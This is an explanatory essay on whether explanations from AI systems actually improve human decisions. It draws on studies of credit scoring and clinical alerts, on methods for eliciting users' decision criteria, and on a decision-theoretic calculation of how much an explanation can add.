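# Transparency as window dressing: when AI explanations do not help people decide, and how to test for it

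## What explanations are meant to do, and the charge that they are decorative

Explainable AI is research into methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. It matters most when someone has to act on the output, such as a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis or a bank employee reviewing a credit application. The idea is older than the name. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, already had a significant explanation component. They trace the name to a much later project by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

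A loan officer reviewing an application might see a recommendation to refuse it, along with a risk score and a chart of the factors behind the recommendation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, includes a chart of this kind. It starts at 0.3, the model's average score for "bad credit", and shows how each fact about the applicant raises or lowers the score, ending at 0.68. A second chart shows the score for "good credit" going from an average of 0.7 to 0.32. Because the "bad credit" score is higher, the system recommends refusal.

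The officer already knows that the system rates this applicant as risky, and the chart shows which facts raised the rating. This helps the officer decide whether to approve or refuse only if it lets the officer notice a problem, such as a wrong entry or a factor that deserves less weight for this applicant than the model gave it. If the officer would have decided every case the same way without the chart, it has improved no decisions, however clear it is. If it makes the officer more likely to follow the score whether the score is right or wrong, it is a decorative explanation. Such an explanation changes how people feel about advice, or how often they follow it, without improving the decision it is meant to serve.

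### The main kinds of explanation

Feature attribution methods score how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP and LIME are the best-known examples. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have flipped the outcome. For example, a rejected applicant would have got the loan with $200 more income.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) uses loan applications to show that, even for a very simple model, the weights assigned to inputs may not show what would change a decision. Suppose a model refuses credit only when the loan is too large *and* the income too low, and an applicant has both faults. Correcting either fault would get the loan approved, so there are two counterfactuals. SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes. The second fault added always triggers the refusal, and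 each fault comes second in half the orders, so each gets a weight of 0.5. Now suppose the model refuses when *either* fault is present. The same applicant must correct both. The first fault added now triggers the refusal, but each fault still gets a weight of 0.5. An officer should advise the applicant differently in the two cases, but the SHAP charts are identical.

Some systems explain by similar examples. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a toolkit whose ProtoDash algorithm shows a loan officer earlier applicants with similar profiles, how the current applicant compares with them, and how they repaid. Other systems use a language model to write a narrative about the case in ordinary prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested three models, since overtaken by newer ones, on data from the online lender LendingClub. The models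 reliably reproduced a reference ranking of the factors under controlled prompts, but their unaided explanations matched it poorly. Still other systems display reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a language model writes on its way to an answer. These traces look more like a person's reasons than the other kinds of explanation do, but they may not accurately record what produced the answer.

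### From explanation to better decision

All of these are supposed to start the same chain of effects. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) hypothesizes that good, satisfying explanations give users a good mental model of the system (a working picture of how it behaves), which in turn leads to appropriate trust and good performance. For the loan officer, the chain has four links: the explanation is accurate, the officer understands it, the officer can therefore tell right advice from wrong, and the lending decisions improve.

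The charge that explanations are window dressing has no standard source, but its most defensible version is that the early links in this chain can hold, or appear to hold, while the later ones fail.

People's reports and even their attention can mislead a designer about whether an explanation helps. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at them, but they looked less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking. Their acceptance of advice and their confidence did not change. The paper interprets the explanation as "a reassurance cue". The extreme example is a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no relevant information about the case.

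*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a much larger experiment in which explanations improved people's understanding of an algorithm but not their judgement of its decisions. The 8,860 adults who took part judged five credit decisions, three of them wrong. One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants. Another saw only the features the algorithm had used, how important each was and in which direction it pushed the decision. This second group was much better at naming the most important feature (85% against 67%), and more of them felt confident about challenging a wrong decision (78% against 72%), but they judged slightly fewer decisions correctly (79% against 82%). When the algorithm had ignored a relevant fact, such as an income of £280,000,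 40% of them challenged the refusal, against 51% of the group that saw all the data.

That experiment compared two explanations with each other, so it cannot show how either compares with no explanation. The feature-based version slightly helped people catch a wrong data entry, so the loss was not uniform. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that seeing the algorithm's logic led participants to check whether it had been followed and to stop asking whether it was sound. Their design could not test this.

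The later links sometimes hold. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the information systems researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment with working loan evaluators. Those who could see the algorithm's key factors did not disagree with it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree, because they could spot cases where the factors looked inconsistent with each other. The critique therefore does not hold for explanations in general and has to be tested for each one.

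### Quality, comprehension and appropriate reliance

Testing whether explanations are decorative requires distinguishing three things. *Explanation quality* is how faithful, complete and clear an explanation is, regardless of its effect on users. A faithful explanation accurately reflects what the model computed. *Comprehension* is what a user can correctly infer about the model or the case after seeing the explanation, and can be measured by asking questions with right answers. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Trust is a separate concept, an attitude that may or may not affect what people do.

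Explanation quality, comprehension and appropriate reliance can each occur without the other two. Suppose the bars in the loan officer's chart match the model's computation exactly, but the officer takes the longest bar to be the usual reason borrowers default. The explanation is high-quality, but the officer has misunderstood it. A second officer has only a rule of thumb, "it mostly goes by debt", which describes the computation poorly but predicts most of the scores. This officer comprehends a good deal from a low-quality explanation, but may still accept every refusal, including those based on an out-of-date debt record. A third officer never opens the chart and could not say how the model works, but knows the local farms, and so overrides the system on farmers with seasonal income and follows it on everyone else. If the system does perform poorly on those farmers, this reliance is appropriate,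 though the explanation played no part in it.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), which sets out a way to calculate what an explanation could contribute to a decision, adopts the conclusion of earlier work that properties like faithfulness are neither necessary nor sufficient for better human understanding. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, and explanations can improve one without the other. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people rejected wrong advice about as often as before.

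### Two kinds of misfit

When an accurate explanation fails to help, the reason is often that it does not fit the user's decision criteria, the considerations they weigh in choosing an action. A loan officer weighs the cost of a default against the cost of turning away a good customer, and asks whether this applicant is an exception to the usual pattern. A list of the inputs that moved the score has little bearing on either. Martens and colleagues make a related point by distinguishing two easily confused questions, "Why did the system deny me credit?" and "Why am I not creditworthy?" Feature attributions describe the system, but the officer, who must decide about the person, may well take them as information about the person.

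People who do the same job may also judge an explanation by different criteria. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When the explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants more often overrode the recommendation that would have maximised profit. Someone who weighs fairness would find that explanation highly relevant, while someone who counts only repayments would say it made the decisions worse.

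An explanation can also fail to fit the user's cognitive framework, the concepts, categories and habits of reasoning they use to interpret information. A SHAP value is a feature's signed contribution to a prediction, measured from the model's average output. A credit officer who thinks about employers, collateral and repayment history has no obvious way to relate that number to those concepts, even when the feature is exactly the one to look at. Martens and colleagues imagine a credit officer who receives the 20 most important features with their SHAP values, does not know what the values mean, and believes that low income is the only reason to refuse a loan. The officer concludes that the model is no good and ignores it, although it would have improved the bank's lending.

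The two misfits need different repairs. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the user understands the explanation perfectly. If it still would not affect the user's choice, it does not fit the decision criteria, and better graphics or plainer wording will not fix that. Otherwise, the content is worth keeping and the form needs work.

### "Beware of explanations"

Martens and sixteen co-authors, most of them researchers in information systems and data science, make one of the fullest recent cases for this critique. They define a good explanation as one that fits the recipient's mental model, so whether it is good depends on that person, their goal and the circumstances. They argue that researchers mostly neglect who will receive the explanation. Researchers choose a mathematical definition of a feature's importance and build an algorithm to compute it, without establishing whether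 anyone needs the result. Martens and his co-authors warn that this may create "an illusion of accountability".

They list seven faults an explanation can have, each with an invented example from credit scoring. Most of the faults belong to a link in the chain from explanation to decision, though the list is not arranged that way.

| Fault | Example from credit scoring | What it damages |
|---|---|---|
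| Unfaithful | It lists "employment stability", which the model does not use | Accuracy |
| Unstable | Two SHAP runs with different random seeds yield different "important" features | Accuracy |
| Cherry-picked | The bank mentions income and job tenure, and withholds that a change of gender would also have flipped the decision | Completeness |
| Incoherent | A lay applicant receives SHAP values as the reason for a refusal | Understanding |
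| Irrelevant | It lists every available feature, though most had no effect | Use in the decision |
| Unnecessary | A refused applicant receives 100 features, when $200 more income would have been enough | Use in the decision |
| Revealing | A counterfactual gives away the bank's income threshold | Nothing in the chain; the harm is to secrecy or privacy |

From these faults they derive seven risks, including wrong decisions, manipulation and failure to adopt a useful system. One fault can contribute to several risks. In their example of a wrong decision, a judge throws out a plea agreement because the explanation lists the defendant's unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record as the most important features. The model actually predicts a *low* risk of reoffending, but the judge mistakes the list of features that mattered to the prediction for the prediction itself.

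The paper bases its warning on the literature and its authors' experience, and does not measure how often these faults occur. The journal version, by Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), is a little more careful on this point. It refers to risks where the 2025 text referred to "actual harms", and lists the frequency and severity of each fault first among the topics researchers should now study.

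### The reply: other purposes

Defenders of explanations can answer that explanations have uses besides helping someone decide. Martens and colleagues themselves list at least five purposes: winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning so that people can correct it, improving the model, and helping everyone involved to learn over time. The SHAP chart that doesn't help the loan officer may show a data scientist that the model relies on a variable it should never have been given.

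Explanations are also meant for the applicant. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), which is about public services, treats transparency as a basis for contesting decisions, and a person who wants to appeal against a refusal needs to know what it rested on. Many people would add that a lender owes a refused applicant a reason out of respect, whether or not the reason changes anything. US law already requires lenders to give specific reasons (*LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, 2026).

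This reply is correct but limited, and it means that an explanation can be called "decorative" only relative to some purpose. A bad explanation can still fail the other purposes, which have requirements of their own. An applicant cannot contest a decision with reasons that played no part in it. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) argues more generally that explanations must be true of the underlying process to bring benefits for contestability, rights and safety. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* warns that people can make a model look fair in its interpretability plots while its decisions stay biased. Even a true explanation may not help an applicant who cannot understand it or has nowhere to take a complaint. Murray-Rust and colleagues use the term "nominal" transparency, from David Heald's work on transparency in government, for information that its audience cannot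 understand and use.

Acceptance is one purpose of explanations, but an explanation can achieve it without helping people decide. If an explanation makes loan officers follow the system more often, whether the system is right or wrong, it has fully achieved acceptance, and it is also what critics mean by decorative. A buyer who hears that a product's explanations "increase adoption" therefore doesn't yet know whether they improve lending.

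## Finding out what users must decide and how they reason

An explanation can improve a decision only if the user has one to make. Before choosing a chart or writing any text, a designer therefore needs to list the actions open to the user, the considerations that favour one action over another, and the questions the user asks when choosing.

Suppose a hospital doctor gets an alert that a patient has a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor can start antibiotics at once, order blood tests and look again in an hour, call the intensive care team, or dismiss the alert. Waiting could kill a patient who has sepsis, but unnecessary antibiotics can also do harm, and recent surgery might explain the signs that triggered the alert. The doctor may well ask "Is that heart rate current?" or "Does the score allow for the operation?" and is less likely to ask how the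 model works.

Making the lists can end a project early. If hospital rules require antibiotics after every alert, the doctor has nothing to decide, and no explanation will change the treatment. Otherwise, the lists can be used to build a formal decision task, which assigns a payoff to each action and makes it possible to calculate how much an explanation could help.

### Methods, and what each one misses

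The most direct method is to watch people work. In a doctoral thesis, *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) studied scientists and AI developers through interviews and contextual inquiry, which combines watching people at work with asking them about it. Observation can pick up information that people use but might not think to mention in an interview. For example, Simkute's literature review describes paper mill operators who had relied on smells and sounds to judge how the process was going, and lost those cues when automation changed their job. But observation does not reveal people's reasons, and it easily misses rare cases, such as a hospital patient for whom an alert is badly wrong.

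Having people say what they are considering as they work through a case gets closer to their reasons. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) used this think-aloud method with physicians treating sepsis and included a box of AI information in some of the cases. Cases without any AI are worth including because they show how doctors reason before an explanation has suggested reasons to them. *CoAX* (2026) also had people think aloud, with no explanation, a chart of each input's importance, or a chart that also showed direction. Each participant worked through ten cases with each of two versions.

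When people fall silent, the researcher can prompt them. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking, lists prompts such as "What did you base your decision on?" The weakness of the method is that people can only report what they can put into words. Experts often judge too quickly to do this, and a prompt may lead them to make up a reason afterwards.

Card sorting makes people set priorities, whereas in an interview they can agree that everything matters. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, used it in the second of six one-hour workshops at Geneva University Hospitals. The initial panel of 31 people included 11 health professionals, as well as patients, students, software developers and administrative staff, and between 20 and 29 people attended each session. The first workshop was open-ended, with participants writing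 their thoughts about AI on sticky notes. For the second, the researchers took 26 candidate requirements from a Swiss e-government standard, the EU AI Act and a Stanford transparency index. Each participant sorted them into "essential", "useful but not essential" and "accessory", without considering feasibility.

The ability to request human review of an automated decision ranked highest, with 84% calling it essential. For an explanation of the determining factors, the model's confidence, and documentation of its training data, the figure was 68% each. People most wanted a way to respond to a decision, which a hospital would have missed if it had asked only which explanations they wanted.

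I would not lean too heavily on this ranking, however.

 

In later workshops, participants rated how much transparency they would need before accepting AI in five clinical scenarios. On that ten-point scale, confidence (8.7) and determining factors (8.6) scored slightly higher than human review (8.2), though the differences were small compared with the spread of answers. The panel also mixed people who make clinical decisions with people affected by them. A patient who wants human review wants a doctor to look at the case, but a doctor is already the reviewer and needs something else.

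Card sorting also misses whatever is not on the cards. Data confidentiality and patient consent kept coming up in the Geneva discussions, but the researchers didn't add cards for them until the last workshop.

A question list is a set of prepared questions that the designer checks against what users ask and what an explanation can answer. It makes explanations easy to compare but leaves out questions that nobody thought of. Some researchers instead ask users afterwards what was missing. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) gives the example of asking which elements people found missing from explanations by SHAP, LIME and a similar method. This works only if users notice what is missing, which they often don't.

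### Misfit with the decision criteria

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about "Alex", an applicant for a higher credit card limit whom a model had given a score of 31. They asked four questions:

- Which three features had the biggest impact on the score?
- Did a given feature raise or lower it?
- What would happen to the score if that feature's value increased?
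- What could Alex change to score 50?

Participants saw three explanations, one at a time, none of which is enough to answer all four questions. A SHAP attribution chart supports answers to only the first two, and a counterfactual to only the last. A set of curves showing how the score would change as each feature varied supports answers to the last two.

Participants rarely concluded that the information was missing. Four of the nine used the attribution chart to infer what would happen if a feature changed. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones, and all nine judged importance from the shape of the curves. Showing all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes, because people held on to the explanation they found most intuitive and sometimes thought another one confirmed their misreading. Nine people are too few to estimate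 how common these mistakes are, but the interviews show how people can fail to notice that an explanation doesn't answer their question. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out when a question goes beyond the explanation on the screen and offers one that fits. In a test with 316 people, it made them significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions.

All four of those questions are about the model, but a doctor may most need to know whether this patient is unlike those the model was trained on. Suppose the patient is pregnant and the model was trained almost entirely on patients who were not. Heart rate and white blood cell count normally run higher in pregnancy. The chart would show both raising the risk, as it would for anyone else with the same readings, so the doctor could not tell from it that the model had been trained on few patients like this one.

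*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) suggests attributions for users who need to understand why an AI made a prediction or want to confirm a decision. Neither use covers the case of the pregnant patient. Looking for confirmation could make things worse, since a doctor who already suspects sepsis would find support for it in the chart.

The table below works through five criteria for the sepsis alert. The example is invented and assumes a chart with one bar for each of the ten most influential inputs.

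| The doctor's criterion | What the chart shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Is a reading wrong or out of date? | Which readings moved the score most, and so which to check first | When staff took each reading, and which values the system estimated |
| Is this patient unlike those the model learned from? | Nothing | The number of similar patients in the training data, and the model's error rate for them |
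| Does the score allow for the recent operation? | Only whether surgery is among the ten largest influences | A full list of the inputs the model uses |
| Which would be worse here, waiting or treating needlessly? | Nothing | How often alerts at this level prove right, and the harm each mistake would do to this patient |
| Would antibiotics help? | Nothing, though it is easy to mistake the bars for things to treat | Evidence about treatment |

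The chart is a real help with the first criterion but only a slight help with the operation. It could still be worth having, because if out-of-date readings cause most of the false alerts on this ward, knowing which ones to check may matter more than everything else in the table.

The gaps need different remedies. A hospital could publish the list of inputs once, in the training material, and show the alert's track record beside the score. A warning about unusual patients would need a separate calculation for each case. Judging the harm of each mistake is partly up to the doctor. No explanation of this model can show whether antibiotics would help, because the model predicts risk, not response to treatment. A counterfactual such as "the score would be lower if the heart rate were 80" also describes only the model. A drug that slowed the patient's heart would lower the score without treating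 the infection.

An explanation can also address the right criterion but not fit the way people work. Simkute finds that experts reject explanations as too technical or as irrelevant to their task or field. One study in the review found that AI tools for clinicians did not account for other sources the clinicians used, such as recent journal articles and the norms of their own hospital. In another, physicians had to rearrange a monitor's display to suit the way they worked, so they avoided the system when they were busiest. Busy users could easily avoid an explanation that takes four clicks to open for the same reason. Much of this evidence is about automation in general, including autopilots, and Simkute acknowledges extrapolating from it.

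### Misfit with the cognitive framework

Other explanations contain what users need, but in a form they cannot reason with. Miller (2018) gives the standard account of how people reason with explanations. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argues that AI researchers had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help everyone else.

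Four of Miller's findings bear on design. Explanations are *contrastive*. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, and Miller calls the alternative they have in mind the foil. Explanations are also *selective*. People expect one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number, and their biases affect which ones they pick. Citing causes explains an event better than citing probabilities. Explanations are *social* too, because the person explaining adapts to what they think the listener already believes.

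A SHAP chart compares the model's output for a patient with its average output, but the user did not choose that comparison. It is the wrong one for a doctor who wants to know why the patient has sepsis and not dehydration, or why the alert concerns this patient and not the one in the next bed with the same temperature.

An explanation can also be at the wrong level of abstraction. A model may use forty separate readings where a doctor thinks "getting worse". In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) had people choose between explanations that differed in several ways at once, including level of abstraction, and worked out how much each difference mattered. People preferred specific features for loan decisions, but for targeted advertising they preferred broader categories, such as a type of website instead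 of individual sites. Probably no single level of detail suits every decision.

A simpler problem is that explanations may show inputs in units users don't recognise. A doctor knows that a blood lactate of 4 millimoles per litre is high, but can't interpret the same reading rescaled to 1.8 for the model. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), which compared a dashboard with a chat assistant, participants asked for clinical units and normal ranges beside the inputs, and for plain-language versions of abbreviated labels.

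The same dashboard required some statistical training. When the researchers asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, participants were repeatedly unsure whether to look at that patient's chart or at the ranking for the whole model. With the chat assistant, most participants gave the answer for the individual patient directly, without having to know that these are two different kinds of importance.

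In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) describe a laptop-recommendation chatbot that was built for transparency but presented its explanations in a confusing form. A "Why this ranking?" button opens a chart of how well each laptop matches the shopper's requirements, and another click adds a table of the exact penalties the ranking algorithm computed. Seven people thought aloud while using the chatbot for three shopping tasks. The explanation caused the most severe usability problem, which affected four of them. One participant could not tell what a price penalty of 34% referred to. Another said that a higher number "points me in the wrong direction". The chart was also hard to read with three laptops overlaid.

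The penalties were exactly what the algorithm used, so the explanation was faithful. One participant was confused that a laptop had lost rank over a storage requirement they had never stated. A shopper who understood that penalty could correct the system's assumption and get a better ranking, so the information is worth keeping in another form. Schott and colleagues propose showing how well each laptop matches instead of how much it loses, and letting shoppers confirm or correct the requirements the system has inferred. They have not yet tested whether this helps, and the study did not measure whether anyone chose a better laptop.

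Miller describes how people explain things to each other, so users of AI may not always want short, contrastive explanations. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025), 698 people each read one of six scenarios and ranked six styles of explanation. Overall, people preferred the complete explanation, which listed all the factors. The exception was a refused loan, where people preferred a counterfactual and a comparison with someone who had got the loan. Ramon and colleagues also found counterfactuals unpopular except after a bad outcome.

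These results may fit Miller better than they first appear to. Someone who has just been refused a loan has an obvious foil in mind, while someone looking at a film recommendation may have none. If so, a designer should find out whether users have a foil, and which one, before building a contrastive explanation. But both studies asked people affected by decisions, and a loan officer, who makes them, may have different foils.

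### How much users differ

Developers often try out explanations on colleagues, who may read them differently from the eventual users. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, despite the difference in technical knowledge. Both also liked explanations that seemed humanlike, but they disagreed about what counts as humanlike. A developer could therefore agree with users that an explanation should be "more human" and still build one that doesn't seem humanlike to them.

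How users reason also depends on their expertise in the job. According to research that Simkute reviews, inexperienced weather forecasters follow a fixed set of procedures, while experts work more flexibly from a mental model of the situation. An explanation laid out as a checklist might suit novices but hinder experts.

Differences in personality look less useful to a designer. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, studied need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Their 288 participants judged eight loan applications after eight practice ones, with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with advice and one of four kinds of explanation. People with high and low need for cognition both ranked the applicant's details first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy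 last. Cau and Spano had expected the high group to rank explanations above this information about the AI and the low group to do the reverse. The groups did not differ detectably in accuracy or in how hard they found the task.

This does not rule out an effect elsewhere. Participants knew little about lending, and some earlier studies of easier tasks, such as choosing meals, did find differences. But the result gives a lender little reason to build separate explanations for different personalities. The kind of case mattered more. When the AI's confidence was high, participants ranked the information about the AI above the explanation. Researchers who ask about priorities should therefore ask about several different cases rather than the system in general.

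### Are stated preferences any guide?

Much of this evidence is about what people say they want, and there is good reason to doubt that this is what would help them. In Cau and Spano's study, participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than attribution charts, yet counterfactuals had the strongest association with accurate decisions. That association is tentative because it missed the study's significance threshold in the main test (p = 0.015, against a threshold of 0.01) and met it only in a later analysis. The laptop shoppers remained satisfied with the system even though several of them could not interpret its explanation.

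People may also like an explanation because it agrees with them. About a fifth of Ahn and Alikhani's participants justified their rankings by pointing to particular features, often ones they already considered important. One wrote that "income matters". Such a preference is a poor guide when the model reaches a correct answer for an unexpected reason or a wrong answer for a familiar one. In Geneva, 13 of 29 participants had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 rated it important, including at least nine of those 13.

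This is a strong objection to choosing an explanation by vote but a much weaker one to elicitation as a whole, because a good deal of what elicitation turns up is facts about the work rather than preferences. A researcher can use observation or records to check how long the doctor has between the alert and the decision, which tests they can order, what they already know about the patient and which units they use. The doctor's criteria need checking as well, since an experienced doctor may give weight to a sign that predicts nothing.

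Facts like these can rule out explanations that have no bearing on any choice the user can make, even if people like them. Only a comparison of actual decisions can show whether the remaining explanations help, but elicitation can supply cases for that comparison. In the cases of the pregnant patient and the out-of-date heart rate, for example, a useful explanation should change what the doctor does. A trial without such cases could find that an explanation made no difference only because none of the decisions tested gave it a reason to.

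## Calculating whether an explanation could improve the decision

No explanation can improve a decision that would be the same however well the user understood the case. A designer can often identify such decisions from past records, before building anything or recruiting people for a trial. Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman show how in *Explanations are a Means to an End* (revised 2026). Using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, they treat an explanation as information and value it by how much it could improve the choice.

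### Setting up the calculation

Their main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy. The calculation needs:

- the *actions* open to the doctor (biopsy or no biopsy)
- the *states* the doctor is uncertain about (disease or no disease)
- a *utility function*, u(a, s), which scores each action a in each state s
- a *prior*, the probability of each state before anyone looks at the individual patient
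- the *signals*, meaning everything the doctor can look at before choosing, such as an X-ray, the model's risk score and an explanation of that score

It also needs records of past patients that include both the signals and the true state, to show how often disease occurs with each signal.

A biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't. Skipping the biopsy always scores 0.5 in this example, because without one nobody learns whether the patient had the disease.

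Now imagine an ideal reasoner who knows all these probabilities, works out each patient's risk correctly and always takes the action with the highest expected score. With no signals, this reasoner can only choose one action for everybody. The best average score is

R(∅) = maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

In words: work out each action's average score across all patients, and take the highest. If the reasoner can also see a signal X, such as the inputs to the model, the best average score is

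R(X) = Eₓ[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | x] ]

In words: for each value x that the signal can take, find the action that scores highest among patients with that value, then average those scores over all patients. The *value of information* is the difference between the two:

Δ = R(X) − R(∅)

A signal has value only if it changes the best action for at least some patients. Its calculated value is never negative because, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out, the decision-maker can always ignore it. In practice, people often don't ignore misleading signals, so an explanation can make decisions worse.

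### The biopsy example by hand

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Biopsying everyone scores 0.4 on average and biopsying no one scores 0.5, so the baseline is 0.5.

Suppose the model's inputs divide patients into two equal groups, with risks of 0.7 and 0.1. In the high-risk group, the reasoner orders a biopsy because it scores 0.7, compared with 0.5 for no biopsy. In the low-risk group, a biopsy scores only 0.1, so the reasoner does not order one and scores 0.5. The average is (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6, so the most anyone can gain over the baseline of 0.5 is 0.1.

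Now suppose the risks are 0.45 and 0.35. The inputs still carry information about who is ill, but neither group reaches the 0.5 needed to justify a biopsy. The reasoner therefore orders no biopsy for either group and scores 0.5, as before. No explanation, however clear, can improve on the baseline here.

This conclusion depends on the utility function as much as on the inputs. The score for no biopsy is also the risk above which a biopsy is worthwhile, and changing it changes what the same information is worth:

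| Score for no biopsy | Gain if the risks are 0.7 and 0.1 | Gain if the risks are 0.45 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 |

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, found the same dependence in real data. They took five radiologists' readings of chest X-rays for five conditions, and estimated how often a reading would change the action that an AI model alone would favour. When both kinds of error counted as equally bad, the readings had some value for all 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed case, they had value for only seven, although the radiologists knew just as much. Even where radiologist and model disagreed most, about 97% of readings would not have changed the action. The study is about human knowledge, but the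 same calculation applies to explanations.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from most explanations

SHAP charts, counterfactuals and many other explanations are functions of the case's inputs and the model's prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. If X is the inputs, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, then

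R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The best possible score is the same with or without the explanation. Given the same inputs and prediction, the method produces the same explanation whether or not the patient is ill, so seeing it cannot change the reasoner's estimate of the risk or the action that follows from it. In the biopsy example, a reasoner who knows that a patient belongs to the 0.7 group might see a chart showing that an enlarged heart raised the model's prediction, but the risk would still be 0.7.

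The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one signal is at least as useful as another for every possible decision. The result also holds for explanation methods that involve randomness. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes a related principle, the data processing inequality, which states that processing data, whether deterministically or randomly, cannot add information about its source.

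Explanations may still help people, even though they add nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs. The paper proves that the prediction adds nothing for such a reasoner either, yet it may well help a doctor, who can't look at an X-ray and work out in their head what the model would compute from it. Similarly, a column of 500 figures determines its total, but someone who needs the total still benefits from being given it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise by measuring information relative to what an observer can compute, which means that computation can create information.

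The result means that anyone who claims an explanation will help is assuming that users fall short of the ideal in a way the explanation can remedy. The paper describes two ways this could happen. A doctor may read the inputs imprecisely and find it easier to connect the chart with disease than to connect the X-ray with disease. Or a doctor may judge the risk correctly but choose badly under time pressure. Comparing the chart with their own medical knowledge could help this doctor judge whether the score is right. Someone who knows nothing about either the disease or the model has nothing to compare the chart with and needs more direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

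Limited attention is another shortfall, and it can make less information better. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Yifan Guo and Jann Spiess (2026) simulated readers estimating facts about some 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Highlighting up to ten features chosen for each home cut the readers' losses by more than half compared with highlighting a fixed set. It also beat showing all 43 features other than price. In the model, the algorithm sees the whole case and can leave out facts that would mislead the reader about that particular home. People might be misled in this way, although an ideal reasoner would not be.

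The no-gain result also assumes that the reasoner already has every input. A doctor who sees only a risk score may learn from a chart explaining the score that the patient's last blood test was abnormal. This new information would help even an ideal reasoner, but a plain list of test results would supply it just as well.

### Three values and the order to estimate them

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values, each of which requires more data than the one before.

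The *theoretic value*, R(X) − R(∅), is the value of the inputs to an ideal reasoner. Calculating it requires only past cases with known outcomes, and the result is the same for every explanation method. Hullman explains in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that this upper limit is a property of the task. An explanation can at best help someone extract what the inputs already contain, so if the inputs are worth little, switching from SHAP to LIME won't help.

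The *human-complementary value* is the part of this that people's decisions do not already reflect. It equals R(A, X) − R(A), where A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation. This is how much better an ideal reasoner who knows only those decisions would do if it also knew the inputs, X. Estimating it requires a sample of users' decisions.

In the biopsy example with risks of 0.7 and 0.1, suppose doctors without an explanation order biopsies for 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group, and so score 0.54. An ideal reasoner who saw only their decisions could do no better than copy them, so the human-complementary value is 0.6 − 0.54 = 0.06. The doctors already capture 0.04 of the possible 0.1.

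An earlier version of the paper gives an example with house prices. Knowing a home's age, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal reasoner's average error by 24.2 percentage points. For a reasoner who already had people's price estimates, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points, because the estimates reflected most of what the facts could contribute.

The *behavioural value* is the change in people's actual scores when they get the explanation. Measuring it takes a randomised trial. If the doctors then ordered biopsies for 90% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group, they would score 0.57. The behavioural value would be 0.03, half of the available 0.06. A more alarming explanation might lead them to order biopsies for 90% of the high-risk group and 50% of the low-risk group. They would catch just as many high-risk patients but score 0.49, which is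 worse than their score without an explanation and slightly worse than giving nobody a biopsy.

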